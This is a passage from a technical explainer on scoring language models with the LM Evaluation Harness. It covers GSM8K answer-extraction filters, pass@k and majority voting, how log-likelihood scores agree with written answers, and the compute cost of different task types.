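The filters also differ when a model keeps writing after its answer. If it writes a new problem and solves that too, the strict filter still takes the first marked answer, but the flexible filter takes the last number in the new problem's solution.

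The names "strict" and "flexible" don't always refer to these patterns. GSM8K-CoT, another version of the task, has examples that end in "The answer is", and its strict filter looks for that phrase. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) uses a third version, `gsm8k_llama`, because that version has its own extraction rules.

Number formats in other languages cause further errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that a widely used extraction function for a multilingual version of GSM8K assumes English punctuation. In German, 1.200 means one thousand two hundred and 2,5 means two and a half. The clean-up patterns in the harness's English file would have the same problem with German answers, because they leave "1.200" unchanged and turn "2,5" into "25".

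### How far apart the two scores can be

The choice of filter can decide whether a change to a model looks harmful. *vSkipper* (Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with a modified version that skips some of its layers to save computation. On GSM8K, the modified version scored 5.5 points lower than the original with the harness's flexible filter, but 5.3 points higher with the strict filter.

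They traced this to differences in how the models formatted their answers. The original Llama often wrote a dollar sign after the hash signs or left the hash signs out, so the strict filter could not extract an answer from 271 of its 1,319 responses. The modified model did this less often, and the strict filter failed on 121 of its responses. But it sometimes added a line such as "Confidence: 95%" after its answer, which caused the flexible filter to misread 38 responses.

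Da and colleagues combined the two filters by taking the strict result if there was one and the flexible result otherwise. On this measure, the modification lowered the score by 3.3 points. The combination works well here because each filter can extract answers from the responses where the other fails. It would not help with a response that has no hash signs and ends in an irrelevant number.

Changing the filter can also nearly eliminate a difference between models. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two setups on GSM8K-CoT and found a gap with the strict filter, but with the flexible filter they had 816 and 818 correct answers. The paper does not attribute the whole gap to formatting, because the flexible filter can pick up an unrelated number and reject an answer that the strict filter had correctly accepted.

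Looser rules can also lower a score. Verma saved one set of responses from Qwen3-8B and applied three extraction rules of his own. Taking the last number gave a score of 90.4%, and requiring the hash signs gave 87.9%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "final answer" or for an equals sign gave 54.6%, because it often picked up an intermediate step.

Extraction is also a problem for multiple-choice tasks in which the model writes its answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, asks the model to reason and then state a letter. *ABCD* (2026) tested a series of patterns modelled on the benchmark's official ones. The main pattern, which looks for "answer is", matched more than 95% of responses for most models but only 70% to 80% for two DeepSeek models. Without the paper's backup patterns, those two models would have lost up to 30% of their answers before grading.

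### Sampling several answers to each question

A single greedy response can be unrepresentative, so some tasks set `repeats` to a higher number and sample several responses. This requires `do_sample: true` and a temperature above zero. The harness can turn the responses into a score in four ways:

- Take-first scores only the first response. This is the default.
- The mean is the share of responses that are correct.
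- Majority vote takes the most common extracted answer and scores that.
- Pass@k estimates the probability that at least one of $k$ responses is correct.

For pass@k, suppose the model wrote $n$ responses and $c$ of them are correct. The probability that a random choice of $k$ responses contains only wrong ones is the number of ways to choose $k$ from the $n-c$ wrong responses, divided by the number of ways to choose $k$ from all $n$. Pass@k is the complement:

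$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The harness computes this estimate for each question and averages the results. The LM Evaluation Harness scoring page calls the method the standard Codex formula, after the OpenAI code model for which researchers introduced it in 2021. Generating more than $k$ responses makes the estimate less noisy than generating exactly $k$ and checking whether any is right.

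Here are two invented questions with eight sampled answers each:

| | Question 1 (correct answer 18) | Question 2 (correct answer 40) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted answers | 20, 18, 18, 26, 18, 20, 18, 9 | 40, 35, 35, 40, 35, 35, 12, 35 | |
| Take-first | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pass@4 | 0.986 | 0.786 | 0.886 |

For the second question, six of the eight answers are wrong, so pass@4 is $1 - \binom{6}{4}/\binom{8}{4} = 1 - 15/70 = 0.786$.

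Majority voting helps on the first question, where the wrong answers are scattered, and hurts on the second, where the model repeats the same mistake. Pass@4 is high on both. It is a useful measure if something can pick out the correct response, as tests can for code. For a mathematics problem with no such check, a user who gets four different answers doesn't know which one to trust.

The harness implements majority voting as a filter. Its *Filters* page shows a GSM8K task that generates 64 responses per problem and scores that same set in three ways. One pipeline uses only the first response, one takes a vote among the first eight, and one takes a vote among all 64.

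The harness has to extract the answers before it takes the vote, because 64 written solutions are unlikely to match word for word. Failed extractions also count as votes for "[invalid]". If 20 responses have no readable answer and the most common number occurs 15 times, "[invalid]" wins.

The `take_first` filter can also defeat the purpose of repeated sampling. If a pipeline ends with it, as the GSM8K file's pipelines do, only one response per question reaches the metric. A task that uses the mean or pass@k therefore has to pass all the responses to the metric.

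### Translations, code and open-ended answers

Exact match suits short answers, and the harness has other graders for longer texts. For translation, it offers BLEU, described earlier, and chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives some credit for a correct word with the wrong ending. Both are corpus-level scores, which means the harness pools the counts from all the texts before computing the result. According to the code on LM Evaluation Harness' *lm_eval.scorers* page, averaging such scores over individual texts gives incorrect results.

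For programming tasks, the harness can run the model's code. The documentation has an example grader that runs the code with a ten-second time limit and compares the result with the reference, so two programs that look different but behave the same can get the same grade. Because the code is untrusted, it needs to run in an isolated environment. For the programming benchmark MBPP, *GIST* used a sandbox with limits on time, memory, processor use and file size.

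The harness can also send the model's text to another model for grading. In version 0.5, a contributor writes a short scorer class for this and names the judge in the task file. The documentation's example uses Claude Sonnet 4.6. A score from such a task also depends on the judge and its instructions, so both must stay the same for results to be comparable.

### A wrong format and a wrong answer both score zero

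Exact match gives a zero both to a model that can't do the arithmetic and to one that writes `#### $18`. An average over 1,319 such scores doesn't show how many zeros are of each kind.

The simplest remedy is to count the format failures separately. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (2025), which compares models in English and Bengali, reports a response error rate, the share of responses that don't begin with a valid answer. In the harness, a user can save the responses with `--log_samples` and count how often the strict filter returned "[invalid]". In the layer-skipping experiment, it did so for 20.5% of the original Llama-3-8B's responses, a clear sign that the model's strict score was too low. This count is little help with the flexible filter, which returns something for almost any response that contains a digit.

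Another remedy is to have a language model extract the answer. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) compared this with using a fixed pattern on GSM8K. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 43.7% with the pattern and 75.5% when GPT-4-turbo extracted the answers. GPT-4-turbo agreed with human readers on all 100 GSM8K responses they checked and on 97.7% across three tasks. It only had to find the answer, which is much easier than deciding whether the answer is correct.

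Some developers choose a looser rule. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives both strict and loose scores for GSM8K from its own evaluation code, and uses the loose ones because Gemma 3 models did poorly under the strict rule. This is fair as long as the same rule applies to every model. However, a loose rule that searches for the reference answer anywhere in the extracted text can accept a wrong answer that contains it.

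Strict scoring is still the right choice when another program has to read the model's output, because an answer in the wrong format is then a real failure. But a strict score can mislead people who treat it as a measure of mathematical ability, especially after further training. A model that learns to write four hash signs before its answer can gain many points on `strict-match` without solving any more problems.

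## Do log-likelihood scores agree with what the model writes?

A model can get a question wrong in a log-likelihood task and right when it writes its own answer, or the other way round. Suppose the harness puts the copper question to a chat model in the lettered format, with the chat template on. These are invented probabilities for the first token of the model's reply:

| First token | Probability |
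|---|---|
| "The" | 0.71 |
| "Copper" | 0.12 |
| "To" | 0.08 |
| "B" | 0.006 |
| "C" | 0.004 |
| "A" | 0.001 |
| "D" | 0.001 |

The harness compares only the log-likelihoods of the four letters, so it takes B (glass) as the model's answer and marks it wrong. When the model writes its own answer, it starts with "The" instead of a letter and writes, "The best conductor on the list is copper, so the answer is C." Another model might refuse to answer, or reason for a paragraph and choose A.

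B may score highest among the listed choices even when the model's most probable next token is "The" and its final answer is C. A `multiple_choice` task measures only which listed choice scores highest. The greedy flag shows whether a listed choice is also what the model would write next, but only a `generate_until` task shows the model's final answer.

### How often the scored and written answers match

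Lyu, Wu and Aji (2024), in *Beyond Probabilities*, compared the methods on ten models from 2023. For each question they took the most probable letter, then the most probable answer text, and then the answer in a response that the model wrote. The first two correspond to the lettered and hybrid formats. These are some of their results on MMLU, in percent:

| Model | Best letter matches written answer | Best text matches written answer | Accuracy, written | Accuracy, letter | Accuracy, text |
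|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 25.2 | 23.9 | 37.1 | 24.8 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 81.4 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 76.2 | 67.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.2 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 84.5 | 71.6 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 61.2 |

For LLaMA-1-7B, the scored and written answers match about as often as two unrelated guesses among four choices would. LLaMA-2-13B-chat has nearly the same accuracy when the answer letters are scored as when it writes its answers, but the two methods pick different choices on almost a quarter of the questions.

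As with reordered choices, two accuracies can be close even when many answers differ. The reverse can't happen. A question's mark can change only if the chosen answer changes, so

$$|\text{acc}_{\text{written}} - \text{acc}_{\text{scored}}| \le 1 - \text{agreement}$$

On MMLU, LLaMA-2-70B-chat's log-likelihood accuracy and written-answer accuracy could differ by up to 15.5 points, but they differ by 1.1. On TruthfulQA they could differ by up to 21.9 points and do differ by 19.8, because the written answer is the correct one in nearly all the disagreements. On Belebele, a reading test, the same model's highest-scoring letter matches its written answer 93.4% of the time.

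One MMLU question asks whether the narrator does something clearly wrong in either of two scenes, braking to avoid a ball and teaching children the xylophone. Both kinds of scoring gave C, that only the xylophone lesson is wrong. The written response gave B, that only the braking is wrong. Both answers are incorrect, so this disagreement did not change the accuracy.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) asked six instruction-tuned models from 2023 to answer with a single letter. They compared the most probable letter at the first token with the answer in the full response, which they extracted with a trained classifier. On MMLU, the two differed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral-8x7B and 51.4% for Llama-2-7B-chat. Mixtral's accuracy was almost the same by either method (66.3% from the full response, 65.9% from the first token), but Llama's was 41.0% from the full response and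 34.9% from the first token.

The two studies disagree about individual models. For Llama-2-7B-chat on MMLU, Lyu and colleagues found that 81% of the answers matched, while Wang and colleagues found 49%. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, Lyu and colleagues found 39%, while Wang and colleagues found 85% and 90% for two versions of the model. Lyu and colleagues ended the prompt with "The correct answer is", which makes a letter a natural next token. That could explain why their rate was higher for Llama, but not why it was lower for Mistral. An agreement rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and method of reading the answers.

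### Refusals and copied examples

Log-likelihood scoring can't register a refusal unless refusing is one of the choices. Wang and colleagues saw this most clearly on OpinionQA, a set of survey questions about public issues. Llama-2-7B-chat refused about half of them in writing, and its first-token choice differed from its written response in up to 66.2% of cases. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch. The model also refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, so its written answers scored zero, while the first-token method still recorded a letter for each.

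An example in the prompt can also make the two methods disagree. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B-chat a sample question that ended in "Answer: C", C had the highest probability on about 85% of the survey questions. Its written answers were spread more evenly among the options.

When the choices were shuffled ten times, the written answers to the survey questions changed less than the first-token choices in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers matched.

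### When the first token is not a letter

Chat models often begin with a set phrase. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) measured this on GSM8K with Gemma4-31B-it, an instruction-tuned model. On average, the model's most probable first token had a probability of 0.995, and the twentieth most probable had less than one in a million. Forcing the model to start with one of the less probable tokens only slightly reduced its accuracy, so for this model the first token's probability is a poor predictor of whether the final answer will be right. The first token mattered more in the base version, where accuracy dropped from 70% with the most probable token to 55% with the twentieth.

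Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, measured how often the most probable first token was one of the listed letters. They then placed a fixed prefix at the start of the reply: "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The table shows MMLU results for four instruction-tuned models from 2024, in percent:

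| Model | Top token is a letter | The same, with prefix | Accuracy among letters | The same, with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Phi-4 rarely has a letter as its top token, but it has the highest accuracy when only the letters are compared. A model can rank the correct letter above the others even when all four are improbable. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's top token was a letter only 2.4% of the time, but its accuracy was 97.1% when only the letters were compared.

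However, the order isn't always reliable. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.9% on MMLU without the prefix and 72.1% with it. Without the prefix, an instruction to reply only with one of the options raised the score to 70.2%, so most of the gain didn't require a prefix. For other models, the instruction sometimes lowered scores. The prefix raised the average score of each of the eight models in the study, though a few individual scores fell, including Gemma-7B's on a test of moral decisions.

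The Llama figures with the prefix are slightly inconsistent. Cappelletti and colleagues report that the top token was the correct letter in 64.0% of cases. If the top token was a letter in 99.3% of cases, accuracy when comparing only the letters could be at most 64.7%, not 68.4%. The two measurements probably used somewhat different settings.

The first token can also be an option letter without being the model's answer. In "A possible answer could be C", the first token, "A", is an article. Cappelletti and colleagues call this misinterpretation. It matters most when the reply starts straight after the chat markers. A plain harness prompt ends in "Answer:", which works much like their prefix. With the chat template on, a task author can set `gen_prefix` to start the reply with similar text.

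The harness's greedy flags allow a similar check on any task with lettered answers. If the flag is false for all four letters, the model would have started its reply with something else. A user who saves the responses can count how often this happens. A high count is a good reason to run the same questions as a generation task, though it doesn't make the accuracy wrong.

### Do the two kinds of score rise together?

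Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared the methods across many more models in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, testing 51 with between 0.1 and 67 billion parameters. They scored each option by its likelihood after a prompt that listed all the options, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of short written answers. The two accuracies had a correlation of 0.54 and did not differ significantly in how steeply they rose with model size.

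The paper concludes that ordinary option scoring and prompted answering measure largely the same ability. The evidence is moderate, because both scores rise with model size and would correlate somewhat even if they measured different abilities. The comparison also uses only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the two methods agree on individual questions.

Their main experiment, on 95 models and 88,910 questions, scored answers without a multiple-choice prompt. A language model rewrote every choice as a statement, such as "The material that conducts electricity best is copper". The tested model processed each statement separately, and the statement with the lowest token perplexity counted as its answer. For comparison, the tested model also received the original question with its choices and generated the letter of its answer.

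Many small models were more accurate at ranking statements than at writing an answer letter, while large models were far more accurate at writing the letter. Ranking accuracy rose slowly with model size, and instruction tuning hardly changed it. Accuracy at writing the letter rose steeply, and it overtook ranking accuracy at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in others.

Bondielli and colleagues think instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to act on preferences it already has, without changing those preferences much. But the two tasks differ in difficulty. A model that sees all the choices can compare them, whereas a statement's perplexity depends partly on how common its wording is. The flatter curve could reflect a noisier measure as well as slower growth in knowledge.

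Statement ranking isn't one of the harness's standard formats. The closest is cloze, which keeps the question as context. GPT-NeoX-20B and Mistral-7B differed in a similar way with that format.

### Removing the choices altogether

Chatbot users rarely supply four possible answers, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* which method best predicts whether a model's free-form answer is correct. In answer matching, the model is given only the question and writes a response. A second model then checks whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer.

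They first used the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can check free answers. They compared each method's marks with the program's, using Scott's π, which corrects for chance. If $A$ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and $E$ is the share expected by chance,

$$\pi = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both graders mark half the answers right, $E$ is 0.5, and a π of 0.26 means that they agree on 63% of answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

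| Method | What the tested model sees | Scott's π |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | Question | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | Question | 0.72 |
| Checking each choice separately | Question and one choice at a time | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | Question and all choices | 0.26 |
| Cloze log-likelihood | Question | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the program disagreed, multiple choice marked the model right although its free answer was wrong. Seeing the choices made the problems easier. Cloze scoring removes that advantage, but Chandak and colleagues suggest that its agreement was near zero because it gives the model no chance to work through the problem. Hard mathematics is an extreme case, so cloze scores should match free answers better on questions that need only recall.

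The choices alone can also reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct choice without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. This shows that the choices contain usable clues, but not that an ordinary model uses them.

For questions with answers in words, the researchers compared the methods with human grading on parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models, used to judge whether an answer matched the reference, agreed with human graders about as consistently as two people agreed with each other. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points when models answered without seeing the choices, and the ranking of models changed on both benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, R1-Distill Llama 70B fell considerably in the ranking,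 while several GPT models rose.

Removing the answer choices doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on one day's news questions, with and without answer choices. The gap in accuracy between the two formats ranged from 11% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for GPT-4o-mini, but the models ranked in the same order both times. With only six models and one day's questions, this is a weaker test of rankings than Chandak and colleagues' comparison of 17 models.

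The point at which the model sees the options also matters. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) found in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* that multiple choice was a good guide to free-text performance if the model did all its reasoning before seeing the options. Large models that could reason after seeing them did significantly better on multiple choice than in free text, because they used information in the options.

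Answer matching also has limits. Many multiple-choice questions, like the copper one, make no sense without the list of choices. Removing unsuitable questions cut the benchmarks by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

### The case for each method

Log-likelihood scoring is most useful for base models. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities*, a guide to running harness tasks on a server, points out that the method doesn't require the model to follow instructions or produce a particular format. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) proposes likelihood versions of generation benchmarks as substitutes that need less compute.

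*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues, 2026) gives three more reasons to prefer log-likelihood scoring for its multiple-choice questions on university mathematics: it needs no answer extraction, involves no random sampling, and reduces the influence of the order of the choices. The first is a real advantage, but the second is smaller than it looks because greedy decoding also avoids sampling. The reordering tests described earlier show that the third holds for cloze prompts but not for lettered ones.

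The main objection to log-likelihood scoring is that it leaves out much of what a current model does, such as reasoning before it answers, refusing, or giving an answer that isn't on the list. Lyu and colleagues add that multiple-choice scores don't measure whether an explanation is clear or correct. If people will use a model through chat, its written answers are better evidence of how it will perform.

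Generation has the opposite weakness, because a model can produce the right answer in a format that is marked wrong. Bondielli and colleagues argue that gains in prompted accuracy reflect better answer selection at least as much as better underlying preferences. This may not matter to someone who wants to use the model, since they need it to select and state the answer, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether new training data taught the model any science.

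A low generation score with a high log-likelihood score suggests that the model has trouble with the format or with stating an answer. The opposite pattern suggests that reasoning helped, or that the model's reply doesn't normally begin with an answer letter. Reading a few dozen questions where the methods disagree will usually show which explanation is right.

### Models that return only text

For many commercial models there is no choice of method. A log-likelihood request needs the probability of text that the user supplies, and the server has to return it. NVIDIA's guide describes the exchange:

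1. The harness sends the question and one possible answer as a single text. It uses a completions endpoint, an interface that continues raw text, and not a chat endpoint.
2. The `logprobs` parameter asks for token log-probabilities, and `echo` asks the server to include the input tokens in its response.
3. The harness tokenizes the same text on the user's computer to find where the answer begins, and adds up the log-probabilities from there. The user therefore needs the model's tokenizer as well.

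Some services return probabilities only for the tokens that the model writes. OpenAI's interface gave the 20 most likely tokens at each position for GPT-4o, according to *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark on the morals of fables. The answer letters were consistently among those 20, so an evaluator could compare them. This isn't enough for the cloze format, because scoring " stainless steel" requires the probability of " steel" after " stainless", even if the model would have written something else. Scoring a whole document is impossible for the same reason.

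In 2026, Raimondi and colleagues still could not get token probabilities for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash through the public interfaces they used. Biderman and colleagues note that without these probabilities, evaluators have to rely on generated text or trust the scores developers publish for their own models.

Tables that list open and closed models together may mix two scoring methods. Raimondi and colleagues used the harness's log-likelihood scoring for five open models, but required three closed models to write a number inside a tag and counted any other format as wrong. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%, against 90.6% for GPT-5 and 90.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Raimondi and colleagues describe Qwen3-Coder as approaching the performance of the proprietary systems.

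With 1,500 questions, each of these scores has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the gap is small even before accounting for the difference in method. That difference could shift the gap in either direction, because format errors can lower a closed model's score and reasoning before the answer can raise it. The scoring rule for the open models isn't clear, because the paper's formula divides by the number of tokens and the harness's `acc_norm` divides by the number of characters. All eight models can write an answer, so rerunning the open ones with the closed models' prompt would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

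## Why do some tasks cost far more compute than others?

Comparing open and closed models would require rerunning a log-likelihood benchmark as a generation task, which can take much longer than the original run. The running time depends on how many tokens the model processes and whether it processes them together or one after another.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A model handles a request in up to two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. During decoding, it generates one token per step. A log-likelihood request needs only prefill.

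To predict the 1,000th token, the model needs information from the 999 earlier ones, as the Transformers library's *Caching* page explains. The software keeps this information in a key-value cache, so each step processes only the newest token.

Every forward pass also has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, from the processor's memory. One fetch serves every token in the prompt during the reading phase but only one token during the writing phase, so the processor spends most of the writing phase waiting for memory.

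A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. This example assumes a processor that reads 2 terabytes per second from memory and performs 150 trillion operations per second, about half the peak arithmetic speed of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. A common estimate is that each token requires 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, which gives 14 billion operations per token.

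| | Reading 800 tokens | Writing 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 11.2 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.075 s | 0.028 s |
| Time to fetch the weights | 0.007 s (once) | 2.1 s (300 times) |

Fetching data and doing arithmetic happen at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. Writing the answer takes only 38% as much arithmetic as reading the prompt, but 28 times as long.

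The estimate of 2 operations leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the earlier ones. In a model with the dimensions of Llama-2-7B, attention adds less than 2% for an 800-token prompt, but this percentage grows with the length of the text. Version 0.4.12 of the harness added InfiniteBench, which Sutawika and colleagues describe as an evaluation beyond 100,000 tokens. Processing a prompt of that length would take 9 seconds by the estimate, or about 27 seconds with attention included.

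The estimate also needs adjusting for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral-8x7B has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion at a time, so it needs 26 billion operations per token rather than 94 billion. Running time also depends on how long it takes to fetch the weights. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts that time by three quarters but doesn't change the number of multiplications.

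### How many passes does each question need?

The output type determines how often the model has to run:

| Task | Forward passes per question |
|---|---|
| `loglikelihood` | 1 |
| `multiple_choice` with $k$ choices | up to $k$ |
| `multiple_choice` where every choice is one token | 1, if the backend uses the shortcut described below |
| `multiple_choice` with `acc_mutual_info` | up to $2k$ |
| `loglikelihood_rolling` | 1 per window |
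| `generate_until` | 1 to read the prompt, then 1 per written token |

Strictly, the reading pass already predicts the first written token, so 300 tokens need 299 further steps.

The number of passes alone is a poor measure of how much compute a task uses, because passes differ in length. For example, the extra requests for `acc_mutual_info` are short because they leave out the question. With a 100-token question and four 25-token choices, the ordinary requests total about 500 tokens and the extra ones about 100.

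### Why single-token choices come free

The four requests in a lettered task differ only in their last token, the answer letter. The backend drops that token before it runs the model, so the model's input is the same for all four.

The last row of the output contains a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one pass gives the scores and greedy flags for all four letters. With an 800-token prompt, the model processes 800 tokens instead of 3,200 in four passes.

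Biderman and colleagues describe a more general version of this shortcut. If one choice is " copper" and another is " stainless steel", the pass for " stainless steel" also produces the prediction right after the prompt, so the backend can read the probability of " copper" from it without another pass.

The harness's Hugging Face backend uses a slightly different rule. It groups requests that are identical except for their last token, then runs the model once per group. If each word is one token, " copper" and " glass" share a pass, while " stainless steel" needs a separate one, which it would share with " stainless iron". The rule depends on tokens, not on the question's format, so a cloze question also needs only one pass if each choice is a single token.

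This grouping seems to date from early 2024. EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* list a change named "Group reqs by context". In the 0.4-series code of 2025, the harness's backends for vLLM (a program for running models quickly on one's own hardware) and for commercial services don't group requests, so they process the prompt once for each letter. The same lettered task can therefore take four times as much computation on one backend as on another and give the same score.

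Other evaluation code has similar shortcuts. The MASEval library scores all the choices in one pass if each is a single token, and otherwise runs one pass per choice. In May 2025, the GitHub user davidheineman (2025) proposed a one-pass option for the evaluations run during the training of OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. The option stops with an error if any choice has more than one token.

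Single-token answers also reduce the data a server has to send. A longer answer requires the logits at several positions, and some servers return them for the whole prompt. For an 800-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, at four bytes per number, that is about 410 MB per request, compared with half a megabyte for one position. athitten (2025), a contributor to NVIDIA's NeMo framework, therefore requested logits for the whole prompt only for benchmarks with longer answers, such as ARC, and treated MMLU and LAMBADA as single-token tasks. This is safe for MMLU, where the answers are single letters, but some of LAMBADA's last words take more than one token in many tokenizers.

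### Reusing a shared prompt

The model can't score choices longer than one token from a single row of predictions, but the choices still share a prompt. For a question with a 100-token context and four 25-token endings, the model processes about 500 tokens if it runs on each full text. It processes only 200 if the software runs the context once, keeps its key-value cache and continues from there with each ending.

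Sharing the context saves more when the prompt is longer. If solved examples lengthened the same context to 800 tokens, four separate passes would process 3,300 tokens. Sharing the context would reduce that to 900, close to the maximum saving of a factor of four.

The inference program llama.cpp has its own version of HellaSwag, which processes the context once and reuses it for every ending. The harness's Hugging Face backend processes the whole prompt again for each ending. vLLM can cache a prefix that several requests share, but in 2025 it ignored that cache whenever a request needed the probabilities of prompt tokens, as log-likelihood requests do. Prefix caching is more useful for generation tasks in which every prompt starts with the same solved examples.

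### What batching changes

A processor can work on several requests at once, as a batch. In the writing phase, it uses one fetch of the weights to produce the next token for every request in the batch. In the example above, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.09 milliseconds and fetching the weights takes 7 milliseconds, so up to about 75 requests could share the fetch before arithmetic became the limit.

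The key-value caches reduce this gain, because every request has its own cache and the processor has to fetch that too. A model like Llama-2-7B stores about half a megabyte per token, so the caches of 32 requests with an average of 950 tokens take up 16 GB, more than the weights. This is the writing time per question for 300 tokens:

| Batch size | Fetching only the weights | Fetching weights and caches |
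|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 s | 2.2 s |
| 8 | 0.26 s | 0.34 s |
| 32 | 0.07 s | 0.14 s |
| 75 | 0.03 s | 0.10 s |

Reading the 800-token prompt takes about 0.075 seconds per question at every batch size, because a single prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy. Batching therefore reduces the ratio of writing time to reading time from 28 to less than 2. Newer designs reduce it further. Mistral-7B, for example, shares cached values between parts of its attention mechanism, so it needs a quarter as much cache per token.

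Batches are most efficient when their texts have similar lengths, because many backends pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If one 800-token prompt shares a batch with three 100-token prompts, padding raises the total from 1,100 tokens to 3,200. The harness's Hugging Face backend sorts requests by length to limit this waste. It runs the longest first, which the LM Evaluation Harness guide to custom backends recommends because it gives better estimates of the remaining time. This order also means that if the longest batch is too big for the processor's memory, the run fails within minutes instead of after several hours.

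Answer lengths aren't known when the requests are sorted. A simple backend keeps a batch together until its last answer is finished, so one long answer delays all the others. vLLM avoids this by putting a new request in a slot as soon as one becomes free.

### Long reasoning and repeated answers

A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it answers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, fetching the weights once per token takes 70 seconds in total, and the growing cache raises this to about 85 seconds. Writing the tokens also takes 12.5 times as much arithmetic as reading the prompt.

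Batching helps less here because each request's cache reaches 5.7 GB by the end of its response. A processor with 80 GB of memory therefore has room for only 11 requests at a time. Writing the response then takes about 22 seconds per question, nearly 300 times as long as reading the prompt.

Repeated sampling multiplies the compute a task needs. If a task samples 64 responses of 300 tokens each, the model generates 19,200 tokens per question. The harness sends each repeat as a separate request, so a backend that doesn't reuse prompts also processes the same 800-token prompt 64 times. On such a backend, each question takes 88 times as much arithmetic as processing the prompt once.

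Some scoring methods tell a model when its answer is wrong and let it try again. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares one such method with other ways of scoring multiple-choice questions, using 31 models. Its results agreed best with users' preferences on a public ranking site, but it also used the most compute. Each new attempt adds another response and lengthens the prompt, which includes the earlier responses.

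### Documents and sliding windows

Scoring a document takes little compute for its length because the model processes the text without generating any. The WikiText-2 articles contain 288,768 tokens in Llama 3's tokenizer, or about 141 windows for a model with a context length of 2,048. The arithmetic takes the example model 27 seconds.

Sliding windows process most tokens several times. According to Biderman and colleagues, this can multiply the computation by up to $L/s$, where $L$ is the context length and $s$ is the stride. A stride of 512 would raise the time from 27 seconds to 108. A stride of one token would give almost every prediction the longest possible context, but would take 15 hours. Biderman and colleagues note that some model designs can avoid much of this repeated work by reusing the cache from the previous window.

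### From one question to a whole benchmark

The number of questions can affect compute as much as the output type does. MMLU has 14,042, HellaSwag has 10,042 with public answers, and GSM8K has 1,319. The next table applies the 7-billion-parameter example to all three. It assumes 800-token prompts for MMLU and GSM8K, and 100-token contexts with 25-token endings for HellaSwag. The batches contain 32 requests, or 11 for the long responses. The times are calculated, not measured, and leave out padding and other overhead.

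| Run | Tokens read | Tokens written | One request at a time | In batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, cloze | 5.0 million | 0 | 8 min | 8 min |
| MMLU, lettered, one pass per question | 11.2 million | 0 | 17 min | 17 min |
| MMLU, lettered, one pass per letter | 44.9 million | 0 | 70 min | 70 min |
| GSM8K, 300-token responses | 1.1 million | 0.4 million | 49 min | 5 min |
| GSM8K, 10,000-token responses | 1.1 million | 13.2 million | 31 hours | 8 hours |
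| GSM8K, 64 responses of 300 tokens | 67.5 million | 25.3 million | 53 hours | 5 hours |

A response length of 300 tokens is close to the average in Verma's experiment, so it is realistic for a model that doesn't reason at length.

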